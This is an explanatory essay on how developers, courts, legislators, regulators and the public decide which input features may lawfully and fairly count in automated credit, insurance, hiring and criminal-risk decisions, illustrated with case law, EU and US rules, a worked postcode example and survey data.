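# Who decides which input features count as relevant to an AI decision

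## What it means for a feature to count in an automated decision

Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use computer models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview, what to charge and whom to investigate. These models use facts about each person. People disagree about which facts should be included, and they may mean different things when they call a fact "relevant". For example, a lender finds that postcode helps it forecast missed payments, an applicant objects that an address has nothing to do with paying one's debts, and a regulator worries that the address stands in for race.

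### From features to a decision

A predictive model is a rule that turns features into a forecast of some outcome, called the target. A feature is one item of information that the model takes as input, such as income, postcode or the number of late payments in the past year. In lending, the target is usually default, a borrower's failure to repay. Developers sometimes write the rule by hand. More often they use machine learning, in which a computer searches the records of past borrowers for patterns that connect their features with whether they repaid. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) gives an example of the result: a person with characteristics E, F, G and H has a 5% chance of not paying back the loan.

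That 5% is a risk score. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score as a "statistical lookup table" that gives, for each combination of feature values, the share of people with that combination for whom the outcome occurs. If X stands for the features and Y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, the score for a person with features x is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of default given x. A table for one feature with two possible values has only two rows, which can be filled in by counting past borrowers. With fifty features, almost every row is empty because no past borrower had exactly that combination, so machine learning is used to estimate the missing entries.

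To turn a score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan. The right threshold depends on the cost of refusing someone who would repay and the cost of lending to someone who defaults. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default loses it L. Lending to someone with default risk p is profitable as long as (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so the threshold is G / (G + L). If the two amounts are equal, the lender should refuse only people who are more likely than not to default. If a default loses about 5.7 times what a repaid loan earns, it should refuse anyone whose risk is above 15%. The amounts G and L come from the lender's business and are not in the data.

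The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (a settlement filed in court) of July 2025 describes how the student lender Earnest Operations handled applications. Earnest applied "knockout rules", fixed conditions that led to automatic refusal, before the main risk score. Until June 2023, one of these rules turned away anybody without at least a green card, before any assessment of their ability to repay. The document also distinguishes "inputs", the features that a model considers and uses, from "weighted inputs", which affect the score. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement, but the distinction is useful whatever the merits of the case, because a feature can be in the application file, or even enter the model, without affecting the result.

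Discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, sex or age. Legislatures decide which attributes are protected, and they change the lists. The main US statute on credit discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, at first covered only sex and marital status. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights, but the Act does not list postcode.

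### Three questions in one word

A feature can be relevant in the sense that it improves the prediction of the target. This predictive relevance always depends on which target the developer has chosen. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a case from the 1980s in which an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to reproduce human selectors' past choices. To get a good match, he gave negative weights to being female and to being non-Caucasian. Both features helped predict the selectors' choices, but that was no evidence that either predicted who would make a good doctor.

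The question may instead be one of permissible relevance, meaning whether law or morality allows the feature to bear on the decision. Or it may be one of reliance, meaning whether the model's output in fact depends on the feature, or on the same information recovered from other features. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A lender may be forbidden to use a feature even if it helps predict default, as a Finnish case shows. In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company did not look at his income. According to AlgorithmWatch, in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company scored him on place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. Men got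 fewer points than women because men default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000. The tribunal also held that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. It did not need that claim to reach its decision, and the claim is doubtful if default rates do differ between town and country.

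The hiring company HireVue used a feature in its models that predicted very little. HireVue sells assessments of video interviews, and its software used to rate candidates partly on their facial expressions. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Fortune that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). What candidates said mattered far more. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company stopped using facial analysis in March 2020. HireVue's chief executive said such a small gain was not worth the worry about bias.

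The features a model relies on can also differ from the reasons an applicant is given. US lenders must give specific reasons when they turn someone down. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's staff picked those reasons from a drop-down menu, and that some versions of the menu left out educational features that had counted in the score, such as the applicant's type of degree or the rank of their school. It also alleges that employees chose another reason when the true one was missing, and that in other cases they had to work out why the model had declined someone without being able to see how it had reached that result. If this is right, an applicant who tried to improve their finances because of the letter could have been working on the wrong thing.

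### Who can answer

Developers are usually the first to decide which features count. They choose the target and which features to collect, and both choices can bias the result before training begins. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. This definition puts people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, even where they do the job better, if they are poorer on average and poorer people live further from work.

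After making these choices, developers can use the training data to determine much of the rest. Machine learning, in the words of the same textbook's *Introduction*, lets people "defer the question of relevance to the data themselves". But the data can show only how well a feature predicts an outcome. In the *Introduction*'s example, young defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for it because they regard the young as less to blame.

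Legislators, regulators and judges decide whether a feature is permitted, and their disagreements involve two legal concepts. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender takes points off an applicant for being a man. European Union law has a rough equivalent called direct discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The rough EU equivalent is indirect discrimination.

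American credit law showed within a year how much depends on the second term. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the US Department of Education publishes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in 2025 that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that its use therefore violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule under which the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect in July. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the employment and housing statutes but has never ruled on credit. Neither the predictive power of college default rates nor their effect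 on different groups had changed in the meantime.

Lenders do not always accept that any of these bodies should have a say. After the Finnish ruling, Svea Ekonomi's country manager said that no outside body should be able to define credit criteria, though the company never lodged the appeal it had announced. Lenders often decide the criteria themselves because nobody checks. Eight years after the tribunal's decision, the Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) found in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) that some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

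If a dispute over a lender's model reaches court, the parties may call expert witnesses, typically statisticians or computer scientists. These experts can testify on whether a feature predicts the outcome and whether the model relies on it, but the judge decides whether the lender may use it.

The public has no formal say in which features count, but people have opinions about them that do not follow the legal lists of protected characteristics. Some Dutch insurers charged customers more for car insurance if their house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers had found a correlation with accidents. A house number is not a protected characteristic, yet many people would ask what it has to do with driving. People also disagree with each other. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi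 (2018) surveyed people about features for predicting criminal risk and found considerable disagreement over which ones were fair to use.

### A lender that knows only the postcode

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom belong to a protected group. Postcode 1 is home to 80% of the group and 20% of everyone else, and the rest live in postcode 0. The risk of default is 20% for group members and 10% for others in both postcodes. Once the lender knows whether an applicant belongs to the group, the postcode therefore adds nothing to the forecast.

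| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group members | 400 applicants, 80 default | 100 applicants, 20 default |
| Others | 100 applicants, 10 default | 400 applicants, 40 default |
| Everyone | 500 applicants, 90 default (18%) | 500 applicants, 60 default (12%) |

The lender's model does not receive group membership. Postcode is its only feature, so its lookup table has two rows, and the bottom line of the table above supplies them. Each entry is an average of the two groups' risks, weighted by their shares of the postcode's applicants. In postcode 1, 400 of the 500 applicants are group members, which gives

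0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 16% + 2% = 18%.

In postcode 0 the shares are reversed:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 4% + 8% = 12%.

Both predictions are correct as averages. Of every 100 applicants from postcode 1, 18 will default.

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. Everyone in postcode 1 scores 18% and everyone in postcode 0 scores 12%, so it refuses all applicants from postcode 1 and accepts all applicants from postcode 0. It refuses 400 of the 500 group members (80%) and 100 of the 500 others (20%). Of the 500 people it refuses, 410 would have repaid.

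The 100 refused applicants from outside the group have a true risk of 10%, well under the lender's limit, but lose the loan because of who their neighbours are. Meanwhile, 100 group members in postcode 0, with a true risk of 20%, get loans. The model relies entirely on postcode, which predicts default only because it carries information about group membership, and the lender never asked for that information.

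## Features that law forbids, permits or requires

The lender in the example could forecast better by asking applicants whether they belong to the protected group. It would then refuse all 500 members, whose risk is 20%, and accept all 500 others, whose risk is 10%. Of the people it accepted, 50 would default, compared with 60 when it uses postcodes. If the group is a race or a sex, American and European law forbid this, so the lender has ten more defaults. Judges have had to explain why a rule should exclude a feature that improves forecasts, and their explanations differ.

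### When the correlation is real

In the 1970s Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2% alcohol from the age of 18 but made men wait until 21. When a young man and a licensed beer seller challenged the law, the state defended it as a traffic-safety measure, citing figures that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women of that age. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court's justices struck the law down under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They held that a state that distinguishes by sex must pursue an important objective, and that the distinction must be substantially related to it. They accepted that traffic safety was important enough, but found that being male was an "unduly tenuous" fit for drunk driving when only 2% of the young men had been arrested for it.

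Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority had looked at the wrong number. He thought the question was whether young men drove drunk sufficiently more often than young women, and by the arrest figures they did so about eleven times as often. He added that the majority's argument would apply equally to a ban on selling beer to everyone aged 18 to 20, since police arrested only about 1% of the whole age group. That would be a complaint about restricting too many innocent people, which has nothing to do with treating the sexes differently.

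Rehnquist was right about prediction, as the threshold formula for loans shows. Suppose, generously, that refusing to sell someone beer stops them from driving drunk. Let L be the harm done by one drunk driver and G the harm done by denying beer to one person who would have stayed sober at the wheel. A ban on people with risk p is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G. For men p is 2%, so L must be more than 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times G. For women p is 0.18%, so L must be more than about 555 times G. A legislature that puts the ratio between those two numbers has a reason to ban sales to men only. When an outcome is rare, the percentages can be low even for a feature that predicts it well.

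The majority had stronger objections than the one about the 2% figure. Arrest rates may not reflect how many people drive drunk, and the justices suspected that police officers arrested reckless young men but escorted young women home. The gap was much smaller in a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, where 16.5% of male drivers under 20 had drunk alcohol in the previous two hours, compared with 11.4% of female drivers. The law also banned only the sale, so a 19-year-old man could legally drink beer that a female friend had bought.

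Besides questioning the quality of the data, the majority argued in a footnote that statistics alone might support a law under which only black teenagers could drink. It cited a national study in which 15.2% of black adolescents were moderate-to-heavy or heavy drinkers, compared with 25.3% of white adolescents and 28.1% of American Indians. Rehnquist answered that young men, unlike the groups courts usually protect, had no history of systematic disadvantage and needed no special help from judges. The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about whether courts should treat sex like race.

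The evidence in *Craig* was weak, so the case does not show what happens when the evidence is strong. That question reached the U.S. Supreme Court two years later in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Retired women drew the same monthly pension as comparable men but lived a few years longer on average, so the department required women to contribute 14.84% more. Nobody disputed the life expectancies, but the Court still found that the department had broken Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination.

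Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the word "individual" in the statute's ban on discrimination. Many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing back for it in retirement. Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about a class does not justify disadvantaging a member whom it does not fit.

Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that nobody can tell in advance which women those are. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, so it has no excuse for going by the average, but it has no way to determine when she will die. On this view, charging her according to the best available statistics treats her as individually as possible.

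Burger's reply is hard to answer on its own terms, because a woman's pension does have a higher expected cost at the moment she pays her contribution. Stevens had a stronger argument, which was that employers and insurers leave out other factors that predict how long people live. Race was one such factor. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, but nobody thought Title VII allowed an employer to deduct more from white employees' pay. Burger thought that a special exemption covered sex and not race. Marriage mattered even more than sex. In figures for 1949–1951, a 20-year-old man could expect to reach 70.9 if he was married and 60.6 if he was divorced, and unmarried workers subsidised the pensions of married ones without complaint. Every group scheme makes some people pay for others. Stevens thought Congress should decide which of these subsidies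 were unfair, and Congress had done so for sex.

The department also argued that it had based contributions on longevity, which would have brought it within an exception for differences "based on any other factor other than sex". Stevens pointed out that its schedule divided employees perfectly by sex but only roughly by lifespan. The department could not plead cost either, because Title VII has no general defence for discrimination that saves money. Some of its supporters invoked business necessity, the defence that a practice serves a legitimate need of the job or business, but the fund had run on equal contributions since 1975 without any sign of trouble.

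The ruling still allowed sex to affect the price of some pensions. An employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where Title VII did not bind the insurer. Burger found this close to contradictory, since the insurer would use the same statistic.

A 2004 EU directive told member states to stop insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let states allow exemptions where sex was a "determining factor" in the risk and accurate data supported this. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats sued. Advocate General Juliane Kokott accepted much of the insurers' case in her non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010). She reasoned that insurers may assess people in groups because they cannot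 forecast each customer's future, but that the law determines which groups they may form. She thought it obvious, for example, that EU law could not allow a health insurer to charge by skin colour, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it.

Kokott argued that sex deserves the same protection as race because people cannot choose or influence it. She also argued that insurers were using sex as a substitute for facts that are harder to collect. How long someone lives depends heavily on their work, diet, drug use and social circumstances, and as men's and women's lives grow more alike, sex becomes less useful for predicting these factors. She did not accept convenience, or the prospect of higher premiums for some customers, as a justification for the substitution. In her view, only a certain and relevant difference between the sexes could justify treating them differently. A statistical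 association did not meet that standard, even if, as an insurer could argue, a gap in life expectancy is useful whatever its cause.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached her result on narrower grounds in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It reasoned that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes. An exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment, so the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. This reasoning did not depend on the quality of the actuarial tables.

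A separate directive on employment lets occupational pension schemes pay men and women different benefits when actuarial data justify it. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission concluded that the ruling, which rested on narrow grounds, did not affect this rule. The same gap in life expectancy could therefore count in a workplace pension but not in a private policy. In a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a risk score that took account of sex, partly because this made the score more accurate.

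### Traits that are seldom relevant

None of these rulings gives a general test for which traits deserve protection from statistical generalizations. The U.S. Supreme Court offered one in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). Cleburne, Texas, had refused a permit for a home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. A lower court had said judges should examine such decisions closely, because people with these disabilities had suffered grotesque mistreatment, lacked political power and could not change their condition.

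Justice Byron White's majority opinion sorted traits by how often they are relevant. Race, national origin and foreign citizenship are "so seldom relevant to the achievement of any legitimate state interest" that judges presume prejudice when a law uses them. Such a law survives only if the state has tailored it to a compelling interest. Sex usually gives no sensible ground for different treatment, so laws that use it get the intermediate test from *Craig*. Age and intellectual disability are often relevant to legitimate state interests, so a law that uses them needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which Cleburne's refusal lacked.

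White was talking about relevance to a legitimate aim, and a judge cannot learn from a dataset which aims are legitimate. His claim about race would be false if "relevant" meant "predictive", as the life expectancies in *Manhart* show. A critic could object, with some reason, that the test is circular, because judges call a trait irrelevant once they have decided that the state should not act on it. But the presumption also rests on a rough judgement from experience. If most past laws that singled out a race grew out of hostility, a judge has reason to distrust the next one before seeing the evidence for it. The judge is then reasoning from the class to the individual case, which *Manhart* did not allow employers to do. However, a state can rebut the presumption with evidence about its own law, whereas the women in *Manhart* had no way to prove that they would die early.

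*Cleburne* also weakens one of Kokott's arguments. White quoted the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who observed that even people who think immutability matters accept classifications by intelligence or physical disability, on the grounds that those traits are often relevant. Ely thought this left little of the immutability theory. If he was right, the fact that nobody chooses their sex cannot by itself explain why insurers may not use it.

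### Forms a rule can take

Most lenders and employers never litigate such questions, because statutes or regulations already specify which features they may use. The most common kind of rule is a list of forbidden features. Title VII lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a developer can check a model's inputs against that list before training. The weakness of such a list is that it leaves every other feature available. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a system can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, and that most discrimination statutes do not apply to such sorting even if it reinforces social inequality. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an online shop that charges users of a certain web browser more because they are less attentive to prices.

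Lawmakers can leave the list of forbidden grounds open. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, language, property, birth and about ten others. A court could add a new ground to such a list, but a firm can't be sure beforehand whether it will.

Even a short list of forbidden features must be accompanied by a definition of what counts as using one. After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission advised that insurers could still record customers' sex, use it to calculate their reserves and aim advertisements at men or women, but could not let it affect an individual's premium. Insurers could also use features that correlate with sex if they were "true risk factors in their own right". For example, a car insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, although men tend to drive more powerful cars. It could not base premiums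 on the driver's height or weight, presumably because these add little to predictions of driving risk once the driver's sex is known. Where a feature is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, EU law can treat its use as direct discrimination.

Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, bars car insurers from using a feature to set premiums unless the state requires or permits it. Under the resulting section of the state's Insurance Code, insurers must base premiums on the driver's safety record, the miles driven each year and the years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. They may add another factor only if it has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss and the state's insurance commissioner has adopted it by regulation. The rule also limits how much weight these optional factors can carry. Under a rule like this, the Dutch insurers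 who charged more for a house number with a letter in it would have needed permission first, and a correlation with accidents wouldn't have been enough to get it. The commissioner can also remove a permitted factor, as happened with sex in 2019. The drawback is that insurers can't use a good new predictor until an official approves it, and even then they may have to give it less weight than the data justify.

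Other rules depend on where information comes from. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The organisation may not use the score to treat someone badly either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. So a bank can consider missed loan payments when deciding on another loan, but a welfare office that used them to rate people as parents might break the law.

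The EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It bars them from taking that information from social networks and from using the sensitive categories of data in EU data protection law, which include health, ethnic origin and religion. Sex and age are not among those categories, so a lender has to check other laws for rules on using them. In the Finnish case, the lender Svea Ekonomi had not looked at the applicant's income, which would in itself be a fault under the directive.

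General standards apply to the widest range of features but give the least specific guidance on which ones are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. This applies to browsers and house numbers as much as to race. The AI Act places a similar duty on organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring. As far as these organisations control the input data, they must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

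Both standards tie relevance to a purpose that the organisation states. A firm that wants to predict default can say that anything which predicts default is relevant, which brings back the lookup table. The GDPR's "necessary" is stricter, because a feature may become unnecessary once the firm has better information, but somebody still has to bring a complaint.

The invented lender, which decides by postcode alone, would fare differently under each kind of rule.

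| Rule | May it decide by postcode alone? | Who settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden features | Yes, unless the effect on the group is itself unlawful | The legislature, then the courts |
| List of permitted factors, as in California | Only if a regulator has approved postcode | The regulator |
| Consumer Credit Directive | No, because it must consider income and expenses | The EU legislature |
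| GDPR standard | Unclear: postcode separates an 18% risk from a 12% risk, but income might make it unnecessary | The lender, until an authority or court disagrees |

Firms sometimes draw up their own list of relevant features. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, long kept the workings of its scores secret. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on it, which brings tighter restrictions and stronger rights for the people scored. Schufa has since announced a new score based on twelve published criteria, including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. The ruling did not order it to publish a list, so it is partly guesswork how much of the change is due to legal pressure. Schufa still chooses the criteria,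 but someone who has just moved house can now see that the move may count against them and question its relevance to paying a debt.

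## Moral reasons for calling a feature irrelevant, and what people say

Someone who thinks that moving house has nothing to do with paying a debt can argue that a lender ought to ignore the move, even if no law requires it and people who move do miss more payments. There are at least five moral arguments for ignoring a feature that helps predict an outcome. Credit scores, which sum up how a person has handled debt, are a good case for testing them. American car insurers use credit scores because they help predict who will file a claim. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, lists credit scores among the major factors in the price of a policy, along with accidents, speeding tickets, sex and postcode.

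Each argument combines a moral premise with a factual one. If both are true, the insurer has a reason to ignore the score, though it may have stronger reasons to use it.

| Objection | Moral premise | Factual premise about credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | People should not pay more because of something they did not choose | Illness or bereavement can ruin a score |
| No intelligible link | A feature should count only if someone can explain why it predicts the outcome | Nobody can explain what unpaid bills have to do with crashes |
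| Unrelated part of life | Information from one part of life should not count against people in another | Borrowing has nothing to do with driving |
| Disrespect | Decisions should treat people as equals who run their own lives | A higher price marks people with low scores as irresponsible |
| Compounded injustice | Nobody should use a past injustice, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim worse off | Discrimination at work lowers some people's scores |

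### Choice, context and respect

Luck egalitarians, who believe people should be held responsible for their choices but not their luck, defend the first moral premise. Advocate General Kokott relied on a similar premise when she argued against pricing insurance by sex. Credit scores are a difficult case because the factual premise is true of only some drivers. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, American policymakers tried to write exceptions into insurance rules for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. Under such exceptions, an insurer would have to find out why a customer's score was low before using it.

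A relative's criminal record is a clearer case. The questionnaire for COMPAS, which produced the risk score in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, asks whether the defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. Nobody chooses their parents, so by that argument the answer shouldn't count. But the same argument would stop insurers from charging 18-year-old drivers more, so John Hart Ely's objection to immutability applies to it.

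The argument about unrelated parts of life starts from the fact that people give their medical history to doctors and their credit history to mortgage brokers. Kiviat expects that most would balk at switching the two. She cites privacy scholars, including Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum, who found that people's views on who should see information depend on the context. The EU's partial ban on social scoring gives a similar idea legal force. The argument's weak point is that somebody has to decide where one part of life ends. An insurer can reply that borrowing and driving both take self-control. One of Kiviat's respondents reasoned similarly, writing that people who are responsible with credit are probably responsible drivers too.

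Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recalls his earlier view that some discrimination is wrong because it fails to respect people's equality or autonomy. A parole board that holds a father's crimes against his son could be open to this objection, since it discounts the son's ability to live differently. The insurance industry strengthened the objection to credit scores by the way it defended them. Kiviat's earlier study of the policy debate, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), found that statistics alone did not convince policymakers. Industry representatives then said that a credit score was a sign of personal responsibility. This explained why debts would be linked to crashes, but it also made the price of insurance a judgement of the driver's character, which is unfair to a driver whose debts came from a hospital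 stay.

Appeals to respect give a weaker reason to object to features with no social meaning. A Dutch driver who pays more for car insurance because she lives at number 4A may be annoyed, but the insurer has hardly insulted her.

### Carrying an injustice forward

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women in her position are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. Hellman objects even if the forecast is correct, because the insurer takes a wrong done to Amy as its reason for acting and adds a financial harm to the physical one.

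Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one, but that it should prevail in Amy's case. If only one insurer acted on it, that insurer might lose customers to its competitors. A law that binds all insurers would solve that problem, and many American states have one.

Credit history is a harder case. Hellman imagines Darnell, who earns little because of racial discrimination by employers. A lender that replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status may still penalise him for that discrimination, because low pay and stress can affect all three. The objection then applies to so many of the features that predict repayment that it hardly helps the lender choose between them. Hellman concedes that in lending and hiring the objection may help only applicants who fall just short of qualifying.

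Hellman's principle against compounding injustice applies only if someone did wrong. She discusses the use of relatives' records through the example of Brett, a prisoner seeking parole whose father and older brother are both in prison. If nobody wronged Brett, his upbringing was a misfortune, and the principle does not cover it. She leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortunes. In practice, a decision-maker seldom knows why a feature predicts an outcome. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes that courts ask why sex is predictive, and presume against its use if the likely reason is past injustice.

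Eidelson doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He points out that in each of Hellman's examples, the person who loses is already worse off than others through no fault of their own, and many people would think that bad enough without compounding. He thinks the problem is inequality that follows visible traits such as race and gender. For instance, employers who expect less of a group give its members less reason to train, which confirms the expectation. Accurate predictions reproduce this inequality, and would do so even if it had arisen without wrongdoing.

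The two accounts differ on real cases. Eidelson can object to a minimum height for prison guards because it excludes more women than men, but Hellman's principle does not apply because no past injustice made women shorter. Eidelson's account also depends on results. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, he might prefer the old criteria. On this view, anyone deciding whether a feature should count has to know what happens to the group afterwards, not just how the feature is connected with default.

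The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Hellman cites for the view that discrimination is wrong because of its bad consequences, is sceptical of both kinds of argument. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he finds problems in Hellman's principle that he thinks call for several amendments. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, he objects to reasoning from group averages, because distributive justice concerns individuals. The invented lender that decides by postcode refuses 80% of the protected group, but this figure does not show whether the 400 people refused are poorer than the 100 accepted. He also holds that being worse off in one respect, such as access to loans, is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just.

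### Readable rules that make no sense

The remaining argument in the table is that a feature should have an intelligible link to the decision. People often express this as a complaint that nobody understands the model, which can mean two things. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot follow them. They call it nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot think of a sensible reason for them. A simpler model or a better description can fix the first problem but not the second, which people may only notice once they can read the rules.

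One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is easy to state, but the reason for it is unknown. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that the law should forbid using such a link if nobody can explain it and its use puts a protected group at a disadvantage. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich take a similar view of a model that ranks job applicants by musical taste, when taste correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. They would presume that the model is detecting group membership unless the employer can explain why taste predicts performance. Selbst and Barocas reply that the model could be detecting a third, unmeasured trait.

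This dispute is about how far to trust intuition, and there is good evidence on both sides. In favour of intuition, Selbst and Barocas retell the case of a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted complications from pneumonia. Using only patient records, it had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because these patients watched their breathing, came to hospital early and received faster, more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong.

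Intuition worked well there because people already knew how asthma affects the lungs. Selbst and Barocas ask what a doctor would have made of the model if it had linked survival to skin cancer instead. The link might be an accident of the data or a discovery, and the doctor couldn't tell which by intuition. Intuition can also lead people to accept an explanation too easily. A well-known program that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow, and they realised that the explanation would have sounded just as good with either animal.

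Intuition is good at flagging problems when people have independent knowledge of the subject, but it is a poor basis for excluding every feature that seems strange. A rule against all unexplained features would also exclude patterns that nobody would have guessed, which are much of what makes machine learning useful. Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document why they chose their target, data and features, and what they considered and rejected. Such records would help a critic judge whether the developers took care, but would not explain why the choice of browser predicts how long people stay in a job.

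### Two surveys of American opinion

In September and October 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and their co-authors asked 576 Americans about ten features that COMPAS uses. The respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used the program to help decide whom to release on bail, and rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was to use each feature. The percentages below come from 196 of them, who were experienced workers on the online job platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each row, the remaining respondents gave a neutral rating.

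| Feature | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed with each other less. The item on family and friends unfortunately combines people a defendant can choose with people they can't.

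To find out what lay behind the ratings, the researchers also asked about eight properties of each feature:

- whether it can be assessed reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether people can change it by choice
- whether it can cause the outcome
- whether using it can start a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group can cause it

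A simple statistical model used only these answers to predict whether a Mechanical Turk respondent would call a feature fair, and it was right 88% of the time. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time, with neutral answers counted as fair.

Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, while each extra point on the choice scale multiplied them by 1.18. Moving all six points from one end of the choice scale to the other therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.7 (1.18 to the sixth power), slightly more than one point of relevance did. The two properties concerning protected groups had no statistically significant effect.

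The result for relevance is less informative than it looks, because the relevance ratings may partly reflect the same moral judgments they were used to predict. Respondents rated whether a feature was "relevant for making this decision", and someone who thinks judges shouldn't consider school grades could disagree with that statement on moral grounds alone.

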